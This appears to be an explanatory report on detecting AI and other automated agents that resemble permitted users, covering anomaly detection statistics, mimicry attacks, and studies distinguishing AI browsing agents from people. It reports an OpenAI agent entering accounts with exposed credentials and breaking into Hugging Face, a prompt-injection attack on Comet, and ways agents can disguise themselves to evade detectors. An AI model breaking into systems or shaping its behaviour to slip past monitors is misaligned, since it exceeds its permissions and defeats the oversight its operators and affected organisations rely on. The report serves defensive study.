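# Detecting automated agents that behave like permitted users, and what zero trust adds and costs

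## What does it mean for an automated agent to look like a permitted user?

An automated agent is software that carries out a series of actions by itself. Search engines use them to index web pages, and thieves use them to test stolen passwords. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) cites an industry estimate that automated programs produced 51% of all web traffic in 2024. A newer kind, the AI agent, is directed by a language model, which reads a web page or file and picks the next step. A tool carries out that step, and the model reads the result and picks again.

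People who run websites and company networks want some of these programs and not others. An unwanted program is fairly easy to identify when it behaves like nothing else on the system, but much harder when it looks like someone with permission. Sanctioned use here means use that a system's owner permits, by a person or program entitled to it. Mimicry means behaviour that matches sanctioned use in the features a detector observes. It need not be deliberate, since an agent that does a clerk's job with a clerk's tools will resemble a clerk whether or not anyone designed it to.

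### Three situations

An automated agent can look permitted because it passes as a human visitor, because it holds valid credentials that belong to someone else, or because it is authorised but does something its owner did not intend.

AI browsing agents, which operate a real web browser to do tasks for a user, now commonly pass as human visitors. The Educated Guesswork blog post *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* explains how this works. The browser's maker adds a program that lets a language model view a page and use its links, buttons and forms. The model usually runs on a provider's servers, but the browser is the user's own. If the agent shares the user's saved passwords and cookies (the small pieces of data that keep someone logged in), its requests reach the website as the user's.

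Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, which makes an AI-equipped browser called Comet, is probably the highest-profile case. *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter written for Amazon, accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as Google Chrome. The letter also said that Amazon put up a barrier in August 2025 and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got round it. Amazon's later complaint, quoted in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, said that Comet's agent sent the same "user-agent" string (the text a browser uses to identify itself) as Chrome, and that Amazon's engineers had to analyse network traffic and browser data to isolate the agent's activity.

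These are one party's allegations, and the copied string has an innocent explanation. Many sites withhold features from browsers they do not recognise, as Educated Guesswork points out, so practically every browser maker does something to avoid this. Chrome's own string, for example, contains the names of Mozilla and Safari. This explains the shared string better than it explains an update within a day of the block.

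In July 2026, an AI agent belonging to OpenAI used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four different services, according to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026). A login check compares a password or key with the one on file, so it accepts a valid credential whoever supplies it. The same agent also broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, through a malicious dataset that ran code on a processing machine. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the agent then harvested credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face's anomaly detection flagged the intrusion, but the agent took many thousands of actions from a swarm of short-lived machines, which does not much resemble an employee's behavior. The case is therefore weak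 evidence about whether such detection would catch agents that do behave like employees.

An authorised agent can go wrong without an intruder. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes an AI coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it read out all the variables on the computer and leaked live passwords. An outsider can also cause this kind of failure through prompt injection, which means planting text in material an AI agent reads to make the agent follow the outsider's instructions. Educated Guesswork describes a demonstration by the browser company Brave in which a user asked Comet to summarise a Reddit page containing planted text. The attacker gained access to the user's Perplexity account and obtained email from the user's Gmail.

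Which situation applies can depend on which organization is assessing the agent. To the four services in July, OpenAI's agent was an outside agent with a working password, while to OpenAI it was the company's own agent acting outside its permitted limits.

### A records office with 1,000 clerks

In an invented example, a records office employs 1,000 clerks who each open about 40 records a day, or about 40,000 in total. An automated agent is using one clerk's account. For each request, the office's system logs the account name, record number, time and machine, but not whether a person or a program made it.

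Any of the three situations could be behind that account. The clerk may have handed her work to an AI browsing agent without telling anyone. Someone may have stolen her password and set an agent to copy files. Or the office itself may have installed the agent under her login, and it has begun opening records her cases don't require. If the agent opens 40 records a day at a human pace, the logs could look much the same in all three situations.

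### From log to alarm

Behavioural detection means judging an actor by what it does rather than by the identity it presents. The most common form is anomaly detection, which learns what behaviour is normal and flags departures from it. The process has four steps.

Detection starts with turning logs into features, which are numbers a program can compare. From one clerk's day, the office might compute how many records she opened, the typical gap between openings, and the share that came from outside her district. Websites can record much finer detail. Wang and colleagues built a test site whose scripts logged typing, scrolling and mouse movement, then reduced each visit to 50 behavioural features, such as the time between keystrokes and how long each key stayed down. They added 418 features of the browser itself, such as screen resolution and installed fonts. A set of such traits that distinguishes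 one kind of visitor from another is called a fingerprint. The choice of features matters a great deal because later steps can't detect a difference that no feature captures.

Next the system learns a baseline of normal behaviour for a user, an agent or a group. It usually monitors activity for a period before detection begins, as *Combinatorial Optimization based Feature Selection Method* (2019) describes for network intrusion detection. The office's system could learn one baseline per clerk, or one for each team of clerks with similar duties. A personal baseline picks up smaller changes, but it needs enough history, and a clerk who moves to a new desk will deviate from it immediately.

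Each new session or day then gets a score for its distance from the baseline. One simple score takes today's value, subtracts the usual value and divides by the usual spread:

score = (today's count − average count) ÷ standard deviation

Suppose a clerk averages 40 records a day with a standard deviation of 6. A day with 64 records is 4 standard deviations above average, so it scores 4, and a day with 43 scores 0.5. Real detectors use the same principle but combine many features into one score. Products that score accounts and machines against their baselines in this way are called user and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA).

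Finally, a threshold turns scores into alarms. With the threshold at 3, the 64-record day raises an alarm. An agent that opens 40 records in the clerk's name scores 0 on this feature and raises no alarm, and lowering the threshold enough to catch it would flag nearly everyone. Some organisations filter alarms again before an analyst sees them. Hugging Face uses a language model to separate security signals from daily noise, and correlating those signals exposed the July intrusion.

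Some behavioural detection learns from labelled examples instead of comparing behaviour with a baseline. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier, a program that learns to assign cases to categories, on visits they already knew came from seven AI browsing agents or 56 students. Such a classifier can pick up differences that a general measure of unusual behaviour would miss. But it needs labelled examples of the agents it is meant to detect, and the records office will not have these for an agent nobody has noticed yet.

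The older alternative is signature detection, also called misuse detection, which looks for known bad patterns. On a single computer, a signature might be a sequence of requests to the operating system that a particular attack always makes; on a network, it might be a pattern in the data packets. The records office could write one for any account that opens records in strict numerical order, one per second. Signatures produce few false alarms on catalogued attacks. But *Machine Learning Applications in Misuse and Anomaly Detection* (2020) notes that slight variations or blends of those attacks can defeat them. An agent that logs in with a valid password and opens records through the ordinary screen may contain no attack pattern to match. This is the main reason defenders use anomaly detection for such cases, although it raises false alarms because a harmless change of habit also departs from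 the baseline.

Behavioural detection also differs from zero trust, a design in which a system checks every request against policy instead of trusting any request because of where it comes from. A caller with valid credentials may well pass those checks.

### Measuring a detector's errors

Four quantities describe how well a detector works. Suppose the agent in the records office copies files for a thief on each of 20 working days, and the office scores each of its 1,000 accounts once a day. That gives 20,000 account-days, of which 20 are harmful. Suppose the detector raises an alarm on 12 of the harmful account-days and on 200 of the others.

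| Term | Definition | In the records office |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all cases examined that are harmful | 20 of 20,000, or 0.1% |
| Detection rate | Share of harmful cases that raise an alarm | 12 of 20, or 60% |
| False-positive rate | Share of harmless cases that raise an alarm | 200 of 19,980, or about 1% |
| Precision | Share of alarms that point to something harmful | 12 of 212, or about 6% |

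The last two rows are easy to confuse, and the field's terminology makes this worse. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, revisits an influential 2000 paper in which Stefan Axelsson used "false alarm rate" to mean the false-positive rate. A manager who hears that the false alarm rate is 1% could easily conclude that 99 in 100 alarms are genuine, when in the records office 94 in 100 are false. Erbacher complains that, two decades after Axelsson's warning, researchers still lack a clear idea of how low the rate has to be.

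The number of false alarms also depends on what counts as a case. If the office scored every opening separately instead of every account-day, the same 1% false-positive rate would produce about 400 false alarms a day instead of 10. Network monitoring examines far more events. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) estimates that a 1% rate produces thousands of false alarms a day at realistic traffic volumes, enough to make many systems unusable. A buyer can therefore learn very little from a false-positive rate quoted without its unit. Raising the alarm threshold doesn't solve the problem by itself, because the detector then raises fewer false alarms but misses more harmful days. How many more it misses depends on how much harmful and normal behaviour overlap.

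### Machine, owner, harm

Discussions of agents that look legitimate often conflate three questions: whether the user is a machine, who is behind it, and whether the action is harmful. Evidence that answers one of these questions may not answer the others.

Wang and colleagues aim only to detect machines, and they say explicitly that their classifier identifies AI browsing agents regardless of intent. For many years, website owners could treat automation as a rough sign of abuse. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for websites, now rejects that shortcut: "There are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans." A single visit may also involve both a person and a machine. In *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, Lee and Elmore describe a shopper who browses a store themselves and then hands the checkout to an automated assistant.

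Frank Teruel, an executive at Arkose Labs, which sells fraud prevention, goes further. In Security Technology's *Defending Against Online Fraud in the Age of Agentic AI*, he asserts that legitimate and malicious AI agents show identical technical characteristics. The article gives no data for this claim, and it also lists traces that fraudsters' agents leave, including odd timing and many identical actions at once. The claim is compatible with that list if "technical characteristics" covers what an agent runs on and not what it does. Read that way, it is plausible, because two people with opposite purposes can use the same browsing agent.

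Even courts have found it hard to settle who is behind an agent. In March 2026 a federal district court barred Perplexity's Comet agent from Amazon's site because Amazon had not authorised it, even if Amazon's customers had. On August 4 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit threw out the order. According to the law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court reasoned that the user "accessed" Amazon's computers, with the agent's help, because all communication with Amazon passes through the user's machine. Comet takes screenshots on that machine and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions.

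The ruling covers only two anti-hacking statutes and leaves contract claims open. The judges also acknowledged that the result might differ for an agent that had more autonomy or communicated more directly with a site's servers. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place in September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon has since filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. Amazon has also blocked Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, saying among other things that Muse does not identify itself while browsing. The shopper had permitted these agents, but the definition of sanctioned use above depends on the system's owner, which here is the store. The agents were therefore unsanctioned even when they bought exactly what the shopper wanted.

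Whether an agent does harm is a separate question from whether it is a machine and whose it is. Amazon argued that Comet's agent might not pick the best price or product for a customer, but the appeals court found that evidence weak and abstract, as Cooley notes. The leaking coding assistant did do harm, although its users knew that it was a machine and whose it was. Knowing this would not have alerted them to the leaked passwords. In the records office, a supervisor could tell that software was using the clerk's account if the typing rhythm was too even for a human. To learn whether the software was clearing the clerk's backlog or copying files for a thief, the supervisor would have to check which records it opened, whether her cases required them, and where the contents went.

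## How much can any detector achieve when harmful and normal behaviour overlap?

A harmless day and a harmful one can produce the same feature values. A clerk at the records office sometimes opens 44 records because the morning was busy, but an agent that copies four extra records a day in her name also produces days with 44. The overlap between the two kinds of day sets a minimum error rate for every detector that uses the same features, from a simple threshold to a large neural network. Statisticians have known the exact limit for decades.

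### Two distributions and the distance between them

If the office recorded the number of look-ups on a very large number of normal days, it could work out how likely each daily count is. These probabilities form a probability distribution, P. Days when the agent is at work have their own distribution, Q. The detector has to guess whether each new count came from P or Q.

However complicated its workings, a detector splits the possible outcomes into those that raise an alarm and those that don't. Call the alarm group A. The false-positive rate is the probability of A under P, and the detection rate is the probability of A under Q, so

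detection rate − false-positive rate = Q(A) − P(A)

Each outcome in A adds its probability under Q to the detection rate and its probability under P to the false-positive rate. To make the difference as large as possible, A should contain every outcome that is likelier on harmful days and no outcome that is likelier on normal days. The difference for this best choice of A is called the total variation distance between P and Q. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no outcome in common. Since no other choice of A does better,

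detection rate − false-positive rate ≤ total variation distance

Deciding partly at random doesn't help, because a random detector only averages over several choices of A. The bound also means the share of harmful cases missed plus the false-positive rate can never fall below 1 minus the distance. *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* (2012) explains that, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the likelihood-ratio test reaches this minimum. This test divides the probability of an observation under one distribution by its probability under the other and compares the result with a threshold. The identity also applies outside security, and *DOCTOR* (2021) uses it to work out how well any test can spot a classifier's mistakes.

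If daily counts at the records office follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for the number of independent events in a fixed period, their standard deviation is the square root of their average. For a clerk who averages 40 look-ups, that is 6.3, close to the 6 assumed earlier. The agent adds 4 look-ups a day, raising the average to 44. Any given count of 42 or more is then more likely with the agent than without it, so an alarm at 42 gives the largest difference between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate.

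| Alarm when the day's count reaches | False-positive rate | Detection rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 40% | 64% | 24 points |
| 50 | 7% | 20% | 13 points |
| 56 | 1% | 4.6% | 3.6 points |
| 58 (3 standard deviations of 6) | 0.4% | 2.5% | 2 points |

The total variation distance is therefore about 0.24, which is the largest possible gap between the detection rate and the false-positive rate. To reach that gap, the office would have to accept about 400 false alarms a day from its 1,000 clerks. At a more tolerable 1% false-positive rate, it would catch the agent on about one day in 22.

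The bound alone would have allowed a detection rate of up to 25% at that false-positive rate, so it is far too loose where most organisations want to operate. *High-Confidence Minimax Testing with Prescribed Errors* (2026) explains that this is because arguments based on total variation restrict only the sum of the two errors. They can't distinguish a detector that rarely flags normal behaviour from one that rarely misses harmful behaviour. A strict limit on false alarms calls for a different measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is also the natural tool for evidence that builds up over time.

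### Indistinguishable by which features?

If the agent keeps to 40 look-ups a day but replaces four of the clerk's usual records with four that a thief would want, the count has the same distribution as before, so the distance is 0. The detection rate will equal the false-positive rate at any threshold the office picks, and watching for a year won't change that.

But the agent's days match the clerk's normal days only in volume. Suppose the office links its logs to its case files and finds that about 2 of a clerk's 40 daily look-ups normally fall outside her open cases. The agent's four substitutions raise that average to 6. If these counts are also Poisson, the distance between the two distributions is about 0.71. An alarm at four or more outside records would catch 85% of the agent's days and falsely flag 14% of normal days. The agent takes the same number of records as in the first example,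 but this one feature separates its days from normal ones about three times as well as volume did. So a claim that an agent is "indistinguishable" from a person means little unless it states which features were compared.

Adding a feature can't reduce the best achievable difference, though it may not increase it, because an ideal detector can ignore the feature. Similarly, summarising data can lose information but can't add any. If an office stores only daily totals and discards the record numbers, it can no longer run the second test on that data.

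Real detectors have no such guarantee, because they have to estimate both distributions from limited data, and every added feature brings more chance patterns that won't recur. *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Campos, 2026) lists overfitting, which means learning the quirks of the training data, among the drawbacks of having many features. An office that adds 50 features with only six weeks of history could easily end up with a worse detector.

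### Evidence accumulates, but so does the loss

A single day's count is weak evidence, but a thief's agent usually works on more than one day. Over 20 working days, a clerk's normal total averages 800, and the total with the agent averages 880. The gap grows twentyfold over that period, while the random spread grows only by the square root of 20, to about 28. Testing the monthly total requires only adding up the daily counts, and at a 1% false-positive rate it catches about two thirds of the months when the agent is active, compared with 4.6% of single days.

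By then the agent has copied 80 records. To see how the trade between waiting and certainty works in general, take the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each harmful day, compute how many times likelier its count is under Q than under P, and take the natural logarithm. The divergence is the average of this number over harmful days. For Poisson counts with averages of 44 and 40 it is

44 × ln(44 ÷ 40) − 4 ≈ 0.194 nats a day

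where a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. Divergences simply add up over independent days. Total variation distances don't, and Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions*, offer a formula for combining them that is right only up to constant factors.

By the Chernoff–Stein lemma, if the office fixes the share of harmful cases it is willing to miss, the lowest false-positive rate it can reach after n days shrinks roughly as e^(−0.194n), where 0.194 is the divergence per day. Reaching a one-in-a-million rate takes about ln(1,000,000)/0.194 = 13.8/0.194 ≈ 71 days, by which time the agent has about 285 extra records. Each further tenfold cut in the false-positive rate takes about 12 more days, in which the agent gets another 48 records.

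The office can't speed up detection by setting a stricter target. *A Finite-Sample Strong Converse for Binary Hypothesis Testing via (Reverse) Rényi Divergence* (2026) proves that if the permitted false-positive rate falls faster than the divergence allows, the share of harmful cases missed approaches 100% exponentially fast. If the office instead loosened the target to one false positive in a thousand, detection would take about 36 days on the same estimate, but testing 1,000 clerks would produce roughly one false accusation per round.

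These waiting times are approximations. Lungu and Kontoyiannis (2024), in *Finite-sample expansions for the optimal error probability in asymmetric binary hypothesis testing*, set out a correction that grows with the square root of the number of observations. In one of their examples, with 50 observations and a very strict limit on one type of error, the plain formula gave a probability of about one in a million for the other type, when the true figure was almost 10%. For the records office, a normal approximation suggests that a one-in-a-million test catches the agent about 50% of the time by day 58, 68% by day 71 and 90% by day 95. So 71 days is a reasonable middle figure, but an office that wants to catch 90% of such agents should expect to lose about 380 records to each.

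The office also doesn't have to fix the length of the test in advance. A sequential test updates the evidence every day and stops once it is strong enough to conclude that the agent is present or absent. *Second-Order Asymptotics of Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2020) describes Abraham Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz's result that such tests reduce the chances of a false alarm and a missed agent at the best possible rate simultaneously, which a fixed-length test can't do. The 71 days then becomes roughly the average wait before an alarm, and the wait is shorter when the agent's counts happen to be high.

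A better feature shortens detection far more than a better stopping rule does. The count of look-ups outside the clerk's cases has a divergence of about 2.6 nats a day, so reaching the same one-in-a-million target takes about 5 days, during which about 21 records are lost.

All of this assumes that days are independent and that the office knows both distributions exactly. The second assumption is probably more dangerous. If a colleague goes on leave and the clerk's honest workload rises from 40 to 44, the volume test will flag her as quickly as it would flag the agent. More data makes this worse, because a long enough test will detect any persistent difference from the baseline, even a harmless one.

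### When harm is rare, most alarms are false

Suppose the office buys a much better detector, with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate per account per day. By the bound, this requires a distance of at least 0.89. On volume alone, the agent would have to open about 66 records a day before any detector could do so well. Precision still depends on how often harm occurs:

precision = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

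If an intruder uses one of the 1,000 accounts every day, as in the earlier example, the office can expect 0.9 true alarms and 10 false ones a day. The better detector therefore raises precision only from about 6% to about 8%. If an intruder is active on only one day in a hundred, the office can expect an average of 0.009 true alarms a day and the same 10 false ones. Precision then falls to about 0.09%, and staff would check around 1,100 alarms for each real one. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to drop to about one in 110,000.

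In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson applied this argument to a small installation with a couple of dozen users, whose computers write a million log entries a day. Two intrusions a day affect ten entries each, so 20 entries in a million are harmful. Even if the detector catches every one, it needs a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be real, "by which time no one will care less when the alarm goes off". When Axelsson compared this requirement with published tests, the anomaly detectors produced false alarms at least ten times too often, though some signature detectors came close to the required rate.

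Axelsson acknowledged that he had to assume how common intrusions were, because he had no measurements, and how many false alarms a security analyst would tolerate, because nobody had tested it. He also noted that his scenario fits an impostor less well, because someone who uses another person's account probably leaves traces in many more log entries than a quick break-in does. As described above, evidence accumulates, so an account observed for a month is much easier to judge than a single log entry.

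*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, analysed 115 million network alerts from a supercomputing centre between 2018 and 2022. Analysts there faced 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, and only 0.01% had any connection with a successful attack. At least 27% came from attacks that failed. Another 49% were "benign triggers", where the alert was technically correct but the organisation had a good reason for the behaviour, such as keeping an outdated version of Java for an old system. In these cases, harmful and normal behaviour overlap in the features the rule observes, and the reason for the behaviour is the missing feature. The percentages may not apply to an ordinary company, because the centre runs an unusually open network and the alerts came from rules rather than learned baselines. The network alerts also could not have revealed 4 of the 11 successful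 attacks in the period.

Low precision also seems to make people worse at judging alarms. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) describes an earlier experiment in which one group trained on alarms that were 52% genuine and another on alarms that were 12% genuine. Both groups then judged a set of alarms that were 32% genuine. The group trained on 52% genuine alarms caught more of the attacks and made fewer false accusations.

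A detector can still be precise when attacks are rare, provided that several weak signals together separate attacks from normal behaviour well. Roelofs et al. (2024) combined weak alerts at a company with more than 50,000 employees and report that their model found all 592 attacks with only 2 false positives, a precision above 99%. But the model worked on alerts that other tools had already raised, so an agent that set off none of those tools would not have appeared in the data.

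An organisation can also change how it responds to an alarm. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring signals makes the detector useless, and it proposes waiting-time policies as a middle course. Waiting makes sense when evidence is still building up and the harm is slow. In the records office, each day of waiting loses four more records. Waiting would be a poor choice if an agent were about to delete a database.

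### Attackers who choose their own distribution

So far the agent's behaviour has been fixed, but an attacker who knows about the detector can choose behaviour that brings Q closer to P. *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Wagner and Soto, 2002) introduced the term "mimicry attack" for this and tested the idea on a detector called pH. pH monitored the requests a program makes to the operating system, learned which sequences of six consecutive requests occurred in normal use, and treated unfamiliar sequences as suspicious.

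Wagner and Soto assumed that the attacker knows how the detector works and can roughly predict its baseline, since the same software behaves similarly on different machines. They wrote a program that searches for a way to place the attack's necessary requests, in order, among harmless ones so that every run of six requests is already in the detector's database. For one existing attack, the program found such a sequence, with eight necessary requests among about 135. Once the software was ready, finding it took a few hours.

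They tried one attack on one program with one detector, and they checked the sequence against the learned database without running it as a live attack. They concluded that the risk existed but could not say how large it was. They advised designers to observe more, including the details of each request and whether it failed, and to keep the baseline as narrow as possible.

Researchers followed much of that advice. By 2006 they had built detectors that examine the details of each request, which leaves a mimic less freedom than checking only the order of requests. Others found that the opening stage of an attack, when the intruder doesn't yet fully control the program, can look abnormal even if the later steps are well disguised. Both approaches add features that the attacker has to match at once, but neither rules out mimicry, because the attacker can still vary any feature the detector leaves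 out.

### What mimicry costs the attacker

Defenders can fairly reply that an attacker who must behave like a clerk can do only about as much as a clerk. An agent copying one record a second could copy 10,000 records in under three hours, but at four extra records a day it would need 2,500 working days, or about ten years.

The restriction is even tighter if the attacker wants to stay hidden for a long time. *Statistical Windows in Testing for the Initial Distribution* (2018) uses a standard inequality: the total variation distance over n independent observations is at most √(n × divergence ÷ 2). For small additions, the divergence grows with the square of the number of extra look-ups per day. To keep the distance below 0.1 over a working year of 250 days, an agent can therefore add only about 20 look-ups in total. Working four times as long would only double that number. This is a strong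 defence against bulk theft of records through a single account when volume is monitored and the baseline is well known.

It is weaker in several common situations. Some harm needs very little activity, since one record may hold a witness's address and one payment may empty an account. An attacker with 100 stolen passwords can take 400 extra records a day while each account stays at 44, so the defender would have to link the accounts and pool the evidence. An agent can also copy the 40 records a day that the clerk opens anyway. It would collect 10,000 records a year without any extra look-ups, and the office would notice only if it monitored where the contents went. The clerk's cases may not include the records this thief wants, however, and limiting what her account can reach would restrict him further.

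Wagner and Soto's experiment also suggests that disguising an attack affects its speed and its scope separately. Padding eight requests out to about 135 takes a computer almost no extra time, but the loss of scope was more serious. The original attack gave the intruder an interactive command line. Some of the requests this needed never occurred in the program's normal behaviour, so the disguised version could make only a single change to the system, fixed in advance. An attacker has to give up more when the program's normal behaviour is narrower.

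Waiting is easier for software than for people, so delay alone may deter an automated agent less than it would a human thief. The agent still runs risks while it waits, because the clerk may change her password or a colleague may notice something odd. A slow start can also help the agent if the office keeps updating its baseline. Axelsson listed this weakness of anomaly detection, noting that an attacker could teach the system to accept illegitimate activity as ordinary.

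An authorised agent that goes wrong can look normal without trying to hide or limiting what it does, because it is doing its usual job. For example, the office's own agent might open the right number of records at the usual pace, then send a summary to the wrong recipient. The argument about speed and scope doesn't apply in this case.

### From the ideal detector to a real one

The limits above apply to a detector that knows both distributions. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why machine learning had done so much better in other fields than in detecting network intrusions. They observed that researchers had published many anomaly detectors but organisations used very few of them. One reason they gave was that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its training examples than at finding something new. Others were the serious consequences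 of errors, the scarcity of good training data, and the enormous variety of normal network traffic. An alarm about unusual behaviour also leaves the analyst to work out whether it is harmful. They recommended choosing a narrow, well-understood threat and learning why a detector works before trusting its score.

Some of this is out of date, because large public datasets now exist and results like those of Roelofs et al. show that a learned system can do well inside a real company. But Sommer and Paxson still look right about everyday practice. *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories* (2026) reports that rule-based systems remain dominant for detecting intrusions on individual computers.

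Their doubts about evaluation have held up particularly well. Many studies report near-perfect scores on public datasets, but researchers usually choose the test set at random from all the recorded network connections. A single attack can produce thousands of almost identical connections, so the test set contains near copies of the training examples. Campos reproduced such near-perfect results, then tested the same kinds of model on whole attack campaigns held out of the training data. On one popular dataset, the best F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate into one number between 0 and 1, fell from 0.997 to 0.596. The detection rate at the lower score was 47%.

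Part of that fall came from errors in the dataset. On a corrected version, the best score under the strict test was 0.949. But the models transferred poorly between two datasets with similar attacks and different networks. The best model trained on the 2017 data caught 68% of the attacks in the 2018 data. When trained on the 2018 data and tested on the 2017 data, no model scored above 0.46 at separating attacks from normal traffic.

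In one of the better results, a model detected a surprisingly large share of attacks that plant malicious scripts in web pages, even though the dataset left out the content of the traffic, where the evidence for such attacks normally lies. Campos suspects that the model had learned side effects of how the dataset's makers simulated the attacks, such as packet timing, and that it would probably miss real attacks carried out with other tools.

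## Can a website tell an AI browsing agent from a person?

In controlled tests, a website can usually tell an AI browsing agent from a person. Today's agents type, scroll and click in ways that hardly overlap with human behaviour, so even a simple classifier can separate the two. Most of the difference comes from the software that carries out an agent's clicks, so changing that software could remove much of it. The tests also covered few people, whereas a large website has to judge millions.

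### Seven agents and 56 students

Wang and colleagues gave seven agents and 56 undergraduates the same three tasks on a test site: book a flight, put three cheap keyboards in a shopping basket, and post a summary of a forum thread. Five agents come from large AI companies: Atlas and ChatGPT Agent (OpenAI), Claude for Chrome (Anthropic), Comet (Perplexity) and Manus (Meta). The other two, Browser Use and Skyvern, are open source. Each agent made 1,000 visits. Each student did every task three times on their own computer, which should give 504 visits, although the paper reports 546. Every visitor got a copy of the site at a private, random address, so the researchers knew who had produced each recording.

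They trained classifiers on 80% of the visits and tested them on the other 20%. A classifier had to label each visit as coming from a person or from one of the seven agents. The scores below are averages over those eight categories.

| Features used | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| 418 browser features | 0.822 |
| 50 behavioural features | 0.999 |
| Both | 1.000 |

The classifier that used only browser features recognised the students and four of the agents perfectly. It confused Atlas, Browser Use and Claude for Chrome because these three produced identical browser fingerprints when they ran on the same computer. The perfect score for the students is partly due to the study's design, since they used their own laptops and no agent ran on those laptops. Wang and colleagues warn that people and agents may well share fingerprints in practice. An agent installed on a student's laptop would probably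 report much the same screen, fonts and processor as the student's own browsing does.

The 50 behavioural features worked far better. With them, the classifier made almost no errors in any category, and with both sets of features it made none.

### Where the difference comes from

A website can tell most of the agents from people by how they enter text. Atlas, Comet and ChatGPT Agent pasted their text. Claude for Chrome normally filled in a whole field in one step, without keystrokes, and typed only when the researchers told it to. The agents that typed were much faster and more regular than the students.

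| Visitor | Average gap between keys | Average time a key stayed down |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 120 ms | 97 ms |
| Skyvern | 9.5 ms | 11 ms |
| Browser Use | 5.3 ms | 10 ms |
| Manus | 1.4 ms | 53 ms |
| Claude for Chrome, when told to type | 0.6 ms | 0.9 ms |

Every agent's pointer jumped straight to the target it clicked, whereas the students' pointers left a continuous trail across the page. The agents also scrolled in jumps. The amount of scrolling was a less reliable clue, since ChatGPT Agent scrolled further and for longer than the average student. ChatGPT Agent also sometimes pasted with the Windows keyboard shortcut while its browser reported that it was running on a Mac.

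These habits mostly come from the control software that connects the model to the browser. When the model decides to click the search button, the software delivers the click without moving the pointer across the page, so there is no trail of movement. For the open-source agents, the researchers could check this against the code. Skyvern's code inserts most of a long text directly and types only the last 20 characters, with a programmed gap of 10 milliseconds between keys. The measured gap was 9.5 milliseconds. Any language model that works through Skyvern would type this way.

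In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model's reasoning can also be detected. They expected an agent to pause while the model read the page and then act in a quick burst, so they designed four features to measure this pattern. Their data combined more than 14,000 human sessions, 5,000 simulated sessions by conventional bots, and 1,025 sessions in which the model Claude operated Chrome through Playwright, a program that many browsing agents rely on.

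The classifier started with 17 behavioural features, and the researchers removed them one at a time. Removing all four rhythm features did not make it worse at detecting agents. The frequency of mouse-movement events and the variation in click length were together enough to catch every agent without flagging anyone else as one. Playwright generates few or no mouse-movement events, and its clicks all last almost exactly the same time.

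The researchers then disguised 1,274 agent sessions in four increasingly elaborate ways. In the most elaborate one, the pointer followed paths recorded from real people. The classifier still detected every session, because the disguises changed the pointer's path and timing but left other traces of automation around the clicks and scrolling.

A perfect detection rate can also be worthless. In one of the study's side results, a classifier that used only the straightness of the pointer's path caught 100% of agents because it labeled every visitor an agent. Only a third of the visitors it flagged were agents.

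### Detectors that have never seen an agent

Many websites rely on detectors designed for conventional bots. To test how well such detectors identify AI agents, Choudhary and colleagues trained four classifiers on people and conventional bots, then ran them on the agent sessions. A small neural network mistook 39.1% of the agents for people, a more complex one mistook 34.5%, and a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, mistook 30.0%. The fourth classifier, XGBoost, which also uses decision trees, correctly identified all the agents.

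When the researchers added a third category, "agent", all three kinds of classifier they tried identified every agent in the test data in each of ten runs. This does not establish their conclusion that the fault lay in forcing a choice between human and bot, because adding the category also put agents into the training data for the first time. They concede in a footnote that a two-way classifier trained with agents labelled as bots would have classed them as bots. The experiment does show that a detector trained without agents can miss more than a third of them.

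The footnote also gives another reason a separate category is useful. A shop may want to admit agents that buy things but keep out programs that copy its prices, and it can't do that if its detector puts both under one label.

The researchers also dismiss XGBoost's success as brittle because it depended on missing scroll and mouse events. Their own three-way classifiers depend on nearly the same missing events, so if XGBoost's result is brittle, theirs are too.

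The comparison between Wang and colleagues' classifier and Cloudflare's free tools has a similar weakness, because the classifier had trained on roughly 800 visits from each of the seven agents and has no category for any other. It detected all seven, while Cloudflare's tools fully blocked only Manus, which is in Cloudflare's directory of known bots and probably identified itself. Cloudflare stopped some requests from Anthropic's and Perplexity's servers, but Claude for Chrome and Comet, which run on the user's own computer, still finished their tasks. The results do show a real gap in a widely used defence.

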